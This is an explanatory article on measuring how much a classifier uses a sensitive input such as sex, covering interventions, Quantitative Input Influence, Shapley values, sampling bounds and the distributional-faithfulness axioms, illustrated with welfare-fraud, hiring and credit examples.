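# Measuring how much a model uses a sensitive input: causal influence, averages and faithfulness to the data

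## What it means for a model to use an input

Input influence measures quantify how much an automated system's decisions depend on one piece of the information it receives. Computer scientists developed them for systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or select benefit claims for investigation, and the input is often a person's sex, race, age or health. The subject draws on statistics, the theory of causation and anti-discrimination law. Much of the difficulty is that decisions can correlate closely with people's sex without depending on the entry for sex, and men and women can fare equally well even when the decisions do depend on it.

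The models discussed here are classifiers, which take a record with a fixed set of fields and return a decision, or a score that someone turns into a decision by choosing a cut-off. Between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam ran one on its welfare recipients. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an account by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues of their investigation for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the model. It took in 315 fields, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. It passed each record through 500 decision trees and produced a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials referred the top 10 percent for fraud investigation. Despite its complexity, the model is a function, so the same record always gets the same score. A sensitive input is a field whose use in the decision the law restricts or people have reason to suspect.

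How much a field matters depends on the population as well as the function, because the function covers every possible record and most possible records match no real person. In this literature, a population is a probability distribution over records, in which each combination of values has a weight equal to its share of the people under study. In practice, the analyst has a dataset and counts every row equally. The same function may well yield a different number on a dataset drawn from another population. Braun and colleagues could test the Rotterdam model only on the data that the city had trained it on, and they warn that the people in it were not representative of the city's recipients.

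### Group difference, use and social effect

People who ask whether a model "discriminates by sex" may have any of three questions in mind.

Whether decisions differ between groups is a question about association, and answering it requires only a list of decisions and a list of who belongs to which group. Amsterdam built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation from 15 fields, none of which explicitly recorded gender, racial background or any other characteristic protected by discrimination law. Lighthouse Reports found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the first version still flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones.

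Or they may want to know whether the model's output causally depends on the sensitive field, which is what "use" means here. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of causal effect that fits this meaning. One variable has a causal effect on another if setting it to one value instead of some other value changes the probabilities of the other variable's values. Unlike association, which is symmetric, a causal effect runs in one direction.

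Finally, they may want to know whether being a woman, or being Black, changes what people earn, where they live and how often the police stop them, and thereby changes a model's output when it is given their records.

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick use the example of a moving company to distinguish association from use. The company's hiring program receives each applicant's sex and the weight they can lift, which are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 men and 50 women apply, and that 30 of the men and 10 of the women can lift 40 kg. A program that hires everyone who can lift 40 kg hires 60% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points, even though it doesn't use the sex field. The distinction matters legally because the company might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity, but could hardly defend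 a preference for men that way.

Now suppose the company sets two minimum lifts, 40 kg for men and 25 kg for women, and 30 of the 50 women can lift 25 kg. The program hires 60% of each sex, so the gap is gone. But for anyone who can lift between 25 and 40 kg, the entry for sex determines whether the program hires them. An auditor who looked only at hiring rates would misjudge both programs.

### Resetting the field

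An analyst can settle the question of use by experiment. Take one row of data from the moving company:

| Sex | Lifts | Age |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 30 kg | 34 |

The two-bar program hires this applicant, but it rejects the record if the analyst changes "woman" to "man" and leaves the other entries alone. The single-bar program rejects both versions. Setting one input to a chosen or random value while keeping the others fixed is called an intervention. Because it changes only the record and not the applicant, the analyst doesn't need a theory of why the women in the sample lift less than the men.

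A job applicant in the United States once ran the experiment on herself. According to the trade publication HR Dive, she applied to the online tutoring company iTutorGroup with her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again with identical information except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued in May 2022. According to the case summary *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the parties settled in 2023 for $365,000; iTutorGroup denied the allegations. Because a day passed between her two applications, something else might have changed in the meantime. An analyst with access to the model can avoid this problem by running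 both versions of a record at the same time.

Braun and colleagues did this for the whole Rotterdam dataset. They first compared the scores of the actual men and women to measure the difference between the groups. Then they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both copies. They repeated the procedure for all 315 fields. The experiment is simple, but getting the model took them nearly two years. Of the dozens of cities they approached, only Rotterdam gave them that level of access.

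Instead of fixing everyone's sex at one value, an analyst can replace each entry with a random draw from the entries in the population. The result is a second population, the counterfactual distribution, to set beside the real one. For the moving company it looks like this:

| Record | Share of real population | Share after redrawing sex |
|---|---|---|
| man, can lift 40 kg | 30% | 20% |
| man, cannot | 20% | 30% |
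| woman, can lift 40 kg | 10% | 20% |
| woman, cannot | 40% | 30% |

After the analyst redraws sex, half the records still say "man" and 40% still show the ability to lift 40 kg, but the two columns are no longer linked. The single-bar program makes exactly the same hires as before, so it does not use sex. If the analyst redraws lifting ability instead, the program hires 40% of the women, up from 20%, because 40% of the whole population can lift the weight. This correctly shows that the program uses lifting ability. However, the redraw also doubles the share of women recorded as able to lift the weight, and in a population with stronger correlations it would produce records that match no living person.

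### The field and the attribute

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains why the experiment needs so little background knowledge. The paper distinguishes a person's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. The two are normally the same, but an intervention changes the input value while the person stays as she is. The analyst therefore relies on only one causal fact, that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true by construction. The analyst doesn't need to know how sex, strength, schooling and income cause one another outside the computer.

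Resetting an input does not answer questions about the social attribute itself. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes a bank whose classifier sees only an applicant's annual salary and account balance. It rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The classifier has no input for sex to reset, so it does not use sex in the sense above. But her salary might have been different had she been a man. Under the causal model assumed for the example, her male counterpart earns 50,796 and has a balance of 13,852. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider this the fairer comparison, because changing sex while holding salary fixed ignores the effect sex has already had on salary. That seems right as a point about discrimination. However, the figure of 50,796 comes from equations that somebody had to write down, and Alvarez and Ruggieri say that no ground truth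 exists for such a model, which records a view the parties have agreed on.

The same difficulty arises with real data. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They had published records of defendants and their scores, but not the program that computes the scores. Their method needs a diagram of what causes what, which they built using a search algorithm and their own background knowledge. Even with the diagram, the data often narrow an effect only to an interval. For the effect of being male on the chance of a high score, through the charge and prior record, the interval ran from about −6 to +17 percentage points, so the sign is unknown. They put the direct effect of race at exactly zero because their diagram has no path from race to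 the score, not because anyone reran the score with a different entry for race.

Two careful analysts may also draw different causal diagrams. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two assumed causal models of one setting and finds a much smaller effect of gender in the one without a direct arrow from gender to the outcome. The paper concedes that preferring one model on grounds of fairness is a normative judgment. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to avoid relying on an analyst to specify the model. They train a neural network on synthetic tables from known causal models, so that it can estimate from a new table how changing each feature would affect the outcome. Its estimates still depend on causal assumptions, which are now built into the training data. Where several causal models fit a table equally well, the ideal version of their estimator converges, with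 enough data, on an average of the effects those models imply, weighted by how common each model was in training.

Their examples show that the two quantities can differ greatly. A feature caused by the outcome can be very useful for predicting it, as a fever is for predicting an infection, even though lowering the fever does not cure the infection. A cause of the outcome can also be nearly useless to a predictor that already has, as an input, the intermediate step through which the cause works.

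Some philosophers and legal scholars think the problem is conceptual, not only a lack of data. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), object to diagrams that show sex as a separate cause, one that could be switched while everything else keeps its meaning. They argue that complex social relations and meanings make up the category of sex. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), conclude that counterfactuals about race may require an incoherent theory of what race is. If they are right, no amount of data can show what an applicant's record would have been had she been of another race.

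This objection does not apply to the experiment on the field, which treats "woman" as an entry in a column and assumes nothing about what sex or race is. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how the applicant would have fared in life as a man, and a report on a model's use of the sex field should not suggest that it can.

### From yes or no to a number

Under the simplest definition, a model either uses an input or doesn't. For a model f(x, y), where x is the sensitive input and y is all the other inputs, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines x as influential if and only if there are two values x₁ and x₂, and some y, for which f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). In other words, changing x alone changes the decision in at least one case. Computer security has long used the same notion, called interference, for secret data that can affect what a program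 reveals.

One pair of records is enough to prove influence. To disprove it by running the model, the analyst would have to try every combination of the other fields, and 314 fields with only two values each already allow more than 10⁹⁴ combinations. A more serious defect is that the definition doesn't distinguish between degrees of influence. By the EEOC's account, iTutorGroup's software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. (The law firm Seyfarth notes in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the complaint describes a form that asked for a date of birth and applied a cut-off, which is hardly artificial intelligence.) Under that rule sex is influential, but it affects the decision only for applicants aged 55 to 59. If 3 applicants in 100 fall in that band, switching everyone's sex changes 3 decisions in 100. Under a rule that rejected every woman and accepted every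 man, it would change all 100. The definition classes sex as simply influential under both rules, and would do so even if no applicants were aged 55 to 59. Datta and colleagues criticise their own qualitative definition for the same reason, since it is satisfied by "some input, however improbable".

A numerical measure of influence has several uses. If a model has several hundred fields, many of them influential in this minimal sense, an auditor has to know which ones matter appreciably to the people the model is used to assess. A person who has received a decision wants a narrower measure, taken over their own record alone. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract worth €10 a month. It held that a suitable explanation might state the extent to which a variation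 in the personal data would have led to a different result.

Developers who retrain a model need to know whether the new version depends on the field less than the old one did. A yes-or-no test can't show this if both versions use the field. Repair can also require a scale, because a method may need to reduce influence below a threshold. For example, the repair method in the 2017 paper by Datta and colleagues searches for a way to replace the offending part of a program with one whose influence, or association with the protected information, is below a threshold, while losing as little accuracy as possible.

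An influence measure is a rule that turns a model, an input and a population into such a number, and there are three main views of how to build one. The first is to change the input independently of the others, as in the moving-company table. Quantitative Input Influence (QII), the family of measures that Datta, Sen and Zick introduced, works this way. The second is distributional faithfulness, which means that the measure should depend only on what the model does where data occur and should weight each region by its frequency. The third is to use conditional measures, which treat some inputs as unknown and fill them in from their distribution given the known ones, preserving the correlations. These views differ on whether a model's behaviour on combinations that never occur counts as use, whether one average over a population can measure the degree of use, and what a score of zero fails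 to rule out, including use through proxies. Proxies are inputs or intermediate results that are strongly associated with the sensitive attribute.

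## Changing the input independently of the others

The more closely two inputs are correlated, the harder it is to tell from a program's decisions which one it relies on. In 2016 Datta and colleagues proposed breaking the correlation by replacing one input with values drawn independently of the others. This is the method applied earlier to the moving company's single-bar program, where randomising sex left women's hiring rate at 20% and randomising lifting ability doubled it.

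Datta and colleagues defend discarding correlations that exist in the data by a comparison with quantitative information flow, a field of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a program's output. A measure of leakage has to keep the correlations, because an observer can infer a secret from anything correlated with it. But when the goal is to find out which inputs a program acts on, keeping the correlations makes it easy to mistake one input's effect for another's.

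If a model doesn't use an input, replacing that input changes none of the model's decisions, so any statistic computed from them also stays the same. The measured influence is therefore exactly zero, however strongly the input correlates with the others. Measures of association don't guarantee this. The analyst needs a dataset and the ability to run the model on any record, but doesn't need access to its code.

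### One definition, several versions

Let X be a record drawn at random from the population. Let X[i] be the same record after the analyst has replaced input i with an independent draw from that input's marginal distribution, which is the distribution of its values taken on their own. Let Q be any number that summarises how the model treats the records, such as the share of women it hires. The Quantitative Input Influence of input i on Q is

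QII(i) = Q(X) − Q(X[i])

For lifting ability and the hiring of women, this is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Women's hiring rate is 20 percentage points lower with the real entries for lifting ability than with random ones.

Different choices of Q give different versions of the measure. The company's two-bar program, which requires men to lift 40 kg and women to lift 25 kg, shows how much these versions can differ. Of the 50 women, 10 can lift 40 kg and another 20 can lift 25 kg but not 40 kg. Suppose that 10 of the 50 men can also lift 25 kg but not 40 kg. In the table, c is the decision (1 for hired, 0 for rejected), x is one applicant's record, G is a group, and D is the absolute difference between the hiring rates inside and outside G.

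| Version | Formula | Type | Influence of sex in the two-bar program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual outcome | c(x) − P(c(x[i]) = 1) | signed | +0.5 for a woman who lifts 30 kg, −0.5 for a man who does |
| Individual, actual decision | P(c(x[i]) ≠ c(x)) | counts changes | 0.5 for both |
| Group outcome | P(c(X) = 1 in G) − P(c(X[i]) = 1 in G) | signed | +0.20 for women, −0.10 for men |
| Group disparity | D(X) − D(X[i]) | signed | −0.30 |
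| Average unary QII | P(c(X[i]) ≠ c(X)) | counts changes | 0.15 |

All these figures come from the 30 people in the middle band, for whom the sex entry decides the outcome. A redraw changes that entry half the time, so on average it reverses 15 decisions in 100. Ten women lose the job and five men gain it. With everyone still counted in their original group, women's hiring rate falls from 60% to 40% and men's rises from 60% to 70%. The gap between the sexes goes from zero to 30 points, which gives −0.30.

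A signed version shows the direction of an effect, but gains and losses can offset each other. Over all 100 applicants, the influence of sex on the hiring rate is only +0.05. Versions that count changed decisions avoid this cancellation but don't show who benefits. In *Supervising Feature Influence*, Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) named the population average "average unary QII", where "unary" means that only one input changes at a time.

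A redraw often returns the value that was already there, so a program that hires every man and no woman scores 0.5 on this average in a balanced population, not 1. For an input with two values, one of which has share p, the maximum score is 2p(1 − p). If 95% of applicants are men, the maximum is 0.095. A low score for a rare attribute may therefore reflect its rarity more than how little the model uses it, so an auditor should report the maximum next to the score.

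Datta and colleagues measured the gap between groups as the difference between their selection rates. They also considered the ratio, which American regulators use in the "80% rule", under which the rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else. They chose the difference because the ratio becomes unstable when few people in either group are selected.

### What the analyst has to choose

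Datta and colleagues explain that an analyst picks a measure from the QII family by choosing a quantity of interest, an intervention distribution, a difference measure and a way to aggregate over sets of inputs.

The quantity of interest can be almost anything the model produces. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) applies the method to the rating that a recommender system predicts for one user and one film. In their 2017 paper on proxies, Datta and colleagues measured how much an intermediate result inside a program influences the program's final output.

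The intervention distribution supplies the replacement values. The default is the input's own distribution, but a constant suits some questions better. To find out why one person was refused a loan and another was not, the analyst can copy the successful applicant's values into the refused applicant's record. The all-male and all-female copies of the Rotterdam data were also constant interventions. Such interventions take little compute. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents an audit that neutralises a list of proxies for protected attributes, using two model runs per decision. For each decision it flags, the audit provides an altered record that changes the outcome, but it misses any proxy not on the list.

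Replacing an input with a constant can also be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that takes height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. If the programmer codes "male" as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If the programmer codes it as 1, his gender gets a score of −10 in an equivalent model. Drawing the replacement from the data avoids this, because relabelling the values doesn't change who has them.

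The difference measure is subtraction when Q is a single number. When the output is a probability distribution, as it is for a model that decides partly at random, Datta and colleagues suggest a distance between distributions. Counting changed decisions is misleading for such models because decisions can differ by chance. Suppose a model recommends a treatment with probability p for the original record and q for the altered one. One run on each record gives different decisions with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p and q are both 0.9, the input has no effect, but the decisions still differ 18% of the time. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, calls this rate of disagreement without an effect the floor, and reports that it differed by a factor of eight between the actions studied. Measuring the floor for both records and subtracting the average doesn't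 fully solve the problem, because what remains is (p − q)², so a real effect of 10 percentage points would appear as 0.01.

An analyst who changes only one input at a time can skip the choice of aggregation. It matters when inputs work in combination.

### The tests of 2016

Datta and colleagues tried the measure on two public datasets. The first, known as adult, comes from the US census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The other, which they call arrests, comes from a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the model predicts whether someone has ever been arrested from their age, sex, race, region, drug use and smoking. For each dataset they trained four standard kinds of classifier with sex as an input, and then trained them again without it. Two of the eight comparisons show the pattern:

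| | Adult, logistic regression: with sex | Without | Arrests, support vector machine: with sex | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.247 | 0.260 |
| Average unary QII | 0.036 | 0 | 0.149 | 0 |

Mutual information measures how much a person's sex reveals about the decision. It barely changed when the logistic regression was retrained without sex as an input, and in the arrests example it rose. The retrained models evidently recovered much the same pattern from inputs that correlate with sex. The definition guarantees the zeros in the bottom row, so the informative result is in the rows above. An auditor with only those figures could not have told which model took sex as an input.

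On the adult data, the four models that had sex as an input had nearly the same correlation with it, between 0.213 and 0.220, but their average unary QII differed almost fourfold, from 0.012 for the random forest to 0.044 for the support vector machine. Even the highest figure is modest. The data contain 21,790 men and 10,771 women, so the ceiling on average unary QII is about 0.44. The logistic regression's 0.036 is roughly 8% of that.

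When Datta and colleagues switched the quantity of interest to the gap between groups, the ranking of inputs changed. In a decision forest trained on the adult data, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes by 0.09, more than the 0.07 from randomising sex itself. In the arrests data, randomising drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the model's use of drug history made its predictions more equal by race. (Their discussion and charts give these influences the opposite sign to their formula, under which an input that widens the gap has positive influence.)

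These results don't show that the influence measurements are right, because nobody knew in advance how much the trained models relied on sex. To get a case with a known answer, Datta and colleagues assigned ZIP codes to people at random and made a fraction f of the codes discriminatory, meaning that everyone in the protected group who lived in one automatically received a negative decision. On the adult data, the measured influence of sex rose almost linearly as f grew, while that of marital status fell.

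We should expect a straight line because, with random ZIP codes, the population average is (1 − f) times the influence of sex in the fair areas plus f times its influence in the unfair ones. Marital status loses influence because it can't change the outcome for a woman whom the rule has already rejected. So the measure correctly tracks a dependence that was added deliberately. The test was easy, though, because all the discrimination went in one direction and the random ZIP codes weren't correlated with any other input.

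### Inputs that matter only together

If a rule accepts only people who are old and have a high income, it rejects a young person with a low income. Changing either input alone doesn't alter that decision, so each has zero influence on it, even though changing both would reverse it. For more than half of the 19,537 people Datta and colleagues evaluated in the adult data, every input had zero influence. *Influence-directed Explanations for Machine Learning* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, calls the way machine learning systems combine many inputs "converged use" and lists it as one of two main obstacles to explaining them, along with their ability to infer information nobody gave them.

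Set QII deals with combinations by redrawing several inputs at once. If S is a set of inputs and X[S] is the record with all of them redrawn, then

QII(S) = Q(X) − Q(X[S])

The new values for S come from their joint distribution. In practice the analyst copies them all from one other person, which preserves the correlations within S and breaks only the link to the remaining inputs. Suppose that 40% of the population are old with a high income, 40% are young with a low income, and the two mixed types make up 10% each. Redrawing both inputs for the rejected young person then reverses the decision with probability 0.40. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, describes QII as drawing each input separately. That would give a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the 2016 definition uses the joint distribution.

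Marginal QII is the extra effect of adding one input to a set that the analyst is already redrawing:

QII(i, S) = QII(S ∪ {i}) − QII(S)

For the young person, adding income to the empty set contributes nothing, but adding it to a set that already contains age contributes 0.40. To get a single score for income, the analyst has to average over the possible sets somehow. Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. The analyst puts the inputs in a random order, adds them to the redrawn set one by one, and notes how much each one contributes on arrival. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders. Equivalently, with n inputs and v(S) for the influence of redrawing the set S,

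φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i.

For the young person with a low income, whichever input is redrawn first adds nothing and the other adds 0.40, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.20. The rule also rejects an old person with a low income. For this person, redrawing age alone changes nothing, redrawing income alone reverses the decision with probability 0.50, and redrawing both does so with probability 0.40. Income therefore adds 0.50 if it is redrawn first and 0.40 if second, while age adds 0 if first and −0.10 if second. The Shapley values are 0.45 for income and −0.05 for age. Age's score is negative because this person is already old enough, so randomising age can only make acceptance less likely. Scores can therefore be negative even when v is a probability of changing the decision.

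### Why the Shapley value

Shapley proved that his value is the only one that satisfies four axioms. In this setting they are:

- **Symmetry:** two inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal scores.
- **Dummy:** an input that contributes nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the influence of redrawing all the inputs together.
- **Additivity:** adding two influence functions together adds their scores.

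For an individual decision, efficiency means that the inputs' influences add up to the probability that the decision changes when the analyst replaces the entire record with a random one. That probability is the fraction of the population who get the other outcome, which is the 0.40 divided between age and income in both examples.

Datta and colleagues thought that additivity made little intuitive sense for influence, because it implies that multiplying Q by a constant multiplies the influence too. This objection is odd, since QII is a difference between two values of Q and so scales the same way. They didn't need the axiom, however, because H. Peyton Young had shown in 1985 that symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity also uniquely determine the Shapley value. Monotonicity requires that if an input contributes at least as much to every set of inputs in one setting as in another, its score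 in the first setting is at least as high. For example, if sex matters more to one loan decision than to another in every combination of inputs, it should get a higher score for the first decision.

The symmetry, dummy and additivity axioms together force every score to zero if symmetry must also hold between the values of an input, so that swapping the labels "man" and "woman" leaves all scores unchanged. Datta, Datta and colleagues proved this in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) for scores based on a dataset of classified records. Take a model that accepts exactly one type of record, and let s be the influence of sex on it. By symmetry, sex has the same influence on the model that accepts only the matching record with the other sex. The sum of the two models ignores sex, so the influence of sex on it must be zero by the dummy axiom, but additivity makes it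 2s. Hence s = 0, and since any classifier is a sum of such one-record models, every score is zero. Shapley's theorem is unaffected because there an input is either redrawn or left alone, and those two states aren't interchangeable.

To fix this, they replaced additivity with a condition on combining separate sets of observations. The only measure that then fits, up to a constant factor, is the number of times that changing the input changes the outcome. They tested it on Google's advertising with 1,200 simulated users who differed in gender, age and language. The highest score for any input on any ad was 0.167, for language on an ad in Spanish. Average unary QII is close to this count, but weights each replacement value by how common it is.

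The uniqueness theorems don't settle whether an auditor should use the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every set of other inputs equal weight, and its scores need not add up to the total. Datta and colleagues regard the choice between the two measures as partly normative, and point out that neither takes account of which interventions are possible or desirable. Efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total, matters to someone who wants to divide a decision completely among its inputs, but it is less clear why it should matter to an auditor who cares only about race.

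In the 2016 paper, the Shapley value proved most useful for reports on individuals. The arrests model classified one man, "Mr. Z", as likely to have been arrested although he had no history of drug use or smoking. His race, year of birth and sex contributed most to that classification. Another man, from the adult data, was predicted to have a low income despite large capital gains. The model had relied mostly on his marital status, relationship and education, though he might have suspected his ethnicity or his birth in Vietnam.

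### Estimating the numbers by sampling

An exact calculation of average unary QII pairs every record with every other one, which for 30,000 people means 900 million pairs. Sampling is much cheaper. The analyst draws a record at random, draws another independently, copies the value of the input from the second into the first, and checks whether the decision changes. The share of changes in n repetitions is the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that it misses the exact value for the dataset by ε or more:

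P(|estimate − exact value| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Using n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) repetitions is enough to keep that chance below δ. For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, 18,445 repetitions are enough, regardless of the dataset's size. Datta and colleagues used 37,000, based on a looser form of the bound. By the formula above, their chance of exceeding an error of 0.01 was at most about 0.1%. The guarantee covers error from sampling the dataset, but not error from a dataset that misrepresents the population.

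Shapley values take more computation. A contribution can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, twice the range of a changed-or-unchanged count, so the same precision takes four times as many samples for each input. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on selecting text to give to a language model, gives a bound that covers all the inputs at once. For the 13 inputs of the adult data, again with an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that bound requires about 125,000 random orders. In 2016, on an ordinary computer, average unary QII took about a second for three of the four classifiers, and a Shapley report took 7 to 9 seconds. For the fourth, a support vector machine, unary QII took 5 minutes and the Shapley report took 42 minutes.

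Researchers have since found ways to get more accurate estimates from the same number of model runs. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a function to the influence of different sets of inputs and uses samples to correct the function's errors. The guarantee on the estimate's accuracy gets tighter as the fit improves.

### What later work kept and changed

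The idea spread mainly through SHAP, a method for explaining individual predictions that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noted that QII covers more than the scoring of inputs, and that its sampling procedure for Shapley values was nearly identical to an earlier one. SHAP starts with no known inputs and adds the person's real values one at a time, whereas QII starts with the real record and randomises it. Reversing the order in which SHAP adds values gives an order in which QII can randomise them, so the two methods produce the same Shapley values when both draw the missing values independently of the known ones. For a linear score, an input's influence is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, w(x − E[X]), whether it is measured by the Shapley value or by changing that input alone.

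Lundberg and Lee did not regard independent draws as the ideal. They defined SHAP with draws conditional on the known inputs, and used independent ones as an approximation because these are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues replied in 2019 that the approximation was right all along, and that the 2016 paper already contained the reasons at least implicitly. Their argument uses the do-operator, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable as opposed to observing it. For a set T of a model's inputs, it gives

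E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where the remaining inputs keep their joint distribution. Setting one input cuts its link to the others but leaves their links with each other intact, as in set QII.

Janzing and colleagues also answered the objection that these Shapley values are unfair. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is either 1 or 2 and the first equals 2 more often than the second. When both equal 2, the second has the higher Shapley value, even though the function uses both in the same way. They consider this correct because the rarer value explains more of the difference between this output and the average. The example shows that the symmetry axiom applies to the inputs' effects under a particular population, not to the model's formula.

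Researchers still disagree about which distribution to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting attribution scores, says the rule for filling in missing inputs is often the most consequential modelling choice. It recommends changing inputs independently for debugging and for causal questions about the model, assuming the inputs can change independently.

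Changing an input independently of the others also doesn't keep its score stable when a developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated inputs play symmetric roles in the data, any model that relies more on one has an equally accurate counterpart that relies more on the other. In one experiment, where the true effects of the two inputs differed slightly, their ranking flipped at a rate of 0.337 even under the "interventional" setting of the SHAP software. The flips reflect real differences between the models, not an error in the measure. An auditor who finds that a model makes little use of sex should therefore repeat the measurement after the model is retrained.

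*Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) credits QII with the properties that the Shapley value guarantees, but names two major drawbacks. QII requires a lot of computation, though sampling has since reduced the amount. It also requires the analyst to run the classifier on points that aren't in the dataset, which sampling doesn't change.

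## Requiring the measure to be faithful to the data distribution

If nobody under 25 in a population has a high income, redrawing income independently of age creates 22-year-olds with high incomes, and average unary QII counts the model's decisions about them. To keep such decisions from affecting their measure, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) made distributional faithfulness a formal requirement in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They studied image classifiers and argued that a deep network behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike its data. Two of the five authors, Sen and Datta, had helped develop QII two years earlier.

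### Three axioms

Let χᵢ(f, P) be the influence of input i on a model f over a population P. The model has to output a score that varies smoothly with its inputs, because the axioms use partial derivatives. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when input i changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same.

Linear agreement covers the models for which the answer is obvious:

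if f(x) = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, then χᵢ(f, P) = αᵢ

If a credit score is twice the applicant's income plus half their age, the influence of age is 0.5, whoever the applicants are.

Distributional marginality restricts the measure to behaviour where data occur:

if ∂f₁/∂xᵢ = ∂f₂/∂xᵢ with probability 1 under P, then χᵢ(f₁, P) = χᵢ(f₂, P)

Two credit models that respond to age in the same way for every real applicant must get the same score for age, even if they would respond differently to an applicant aged 150. This axiom adapts a principle from cooperative game theory that applies only when the models' derivatives match at every possible input. The axiom is more demanding than the original principle because it applies to more pairs of models. Leino and colleagues call it weaker, though they also note that it implies the original.

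Distribution linearity sets the weights. If P mixes several populations Pₖ in shares wₖ, then

χᵢ(f, P) = Σ wₖ χᵢ(f, Pₖ)

(The paper states this with an integral, which also allows infinitely many populations.)

Each axiom rules out a measure that the other two would permit. Twice the average derivative fails only linear agreement. The derivative at one fixed record, such as one with every field set to zero, fails only distributional marginality, provided nobody has that record. The largest derivative in the data fails only distribution linearity, because a region containing one person could determine the score for a population of thousands.

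### Why only the average derivative satisfies them

Leino and colleagues prove that exactly one measure satisfies all three axioms, the partial derivative averaged over the population:

χᵢ(f, P) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) P(x) dx

The proof starts with a population of a single record a, known as a point mass. Let c be the derivative of f with respect to input i at that record. The linear model c·xᵢ has the same derivative there, so by distributional marginality, input i has the same influence in both models over this population. By linear agreement, that influence is c. Any population is a mixture of single records, so by distribution linearity, the influence of input i over it is the average of the derivatives at those records, weighted by frequency.

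For the model f = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ at the record (3, 5) is 5, so the matching linear model is 5x₁ and the influence of x₁ is 5. At (3, 1), the influence is 1. If half the population has each record, the influence of x₁ is the average, 3.

Now suppose that a lender's model adds 0.1 points per year of age for the 90% of applicants who have a credit history, and 0.6 points for the 10% who don't. The influence of age is

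0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

An average that weighted the two groups equally instead of by frequency would be 0.35. If the lender starts advertising to students and the share without a credit history rises to 40%, the influence doubles to 0.30, although the model hasn't changed. Derivatives of opposite sign would cancel in the same sum.

Statisticians have long used this quantity, which they call the "average marginal effect". *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) reviews it alongside the marginal effect at the mean, which is the derivative at a single record whose entries are all set to their averages. The axioms give a reason to prefer the average marginal effect, because there may be no applicant near the average record.

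### Choosing the distribution of interest

P can cover the whole population or only part of it. Leino and colleagues call it the distribution of interest, and the choice determines what is being measured. For the lender's model, averaging over all applicants gives 0.15, which describes how the model treats age in general. Averaging over only those without a credit history gives 0.6. If P is a single applicant, the result is the derivative at that person's record, which someone who has just been refused might want to know. In the paper's examples, the distribution is one image, all images of cats, or a whole dataset.

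The analyst also chooses the quantity f, as with QII. To find out why a network labelled a picture "sports car" rather than "convertible", Leino and colleagues used the difference between the two scores as f. The most influential part of the network then responded mainly to the region around the car's roof.

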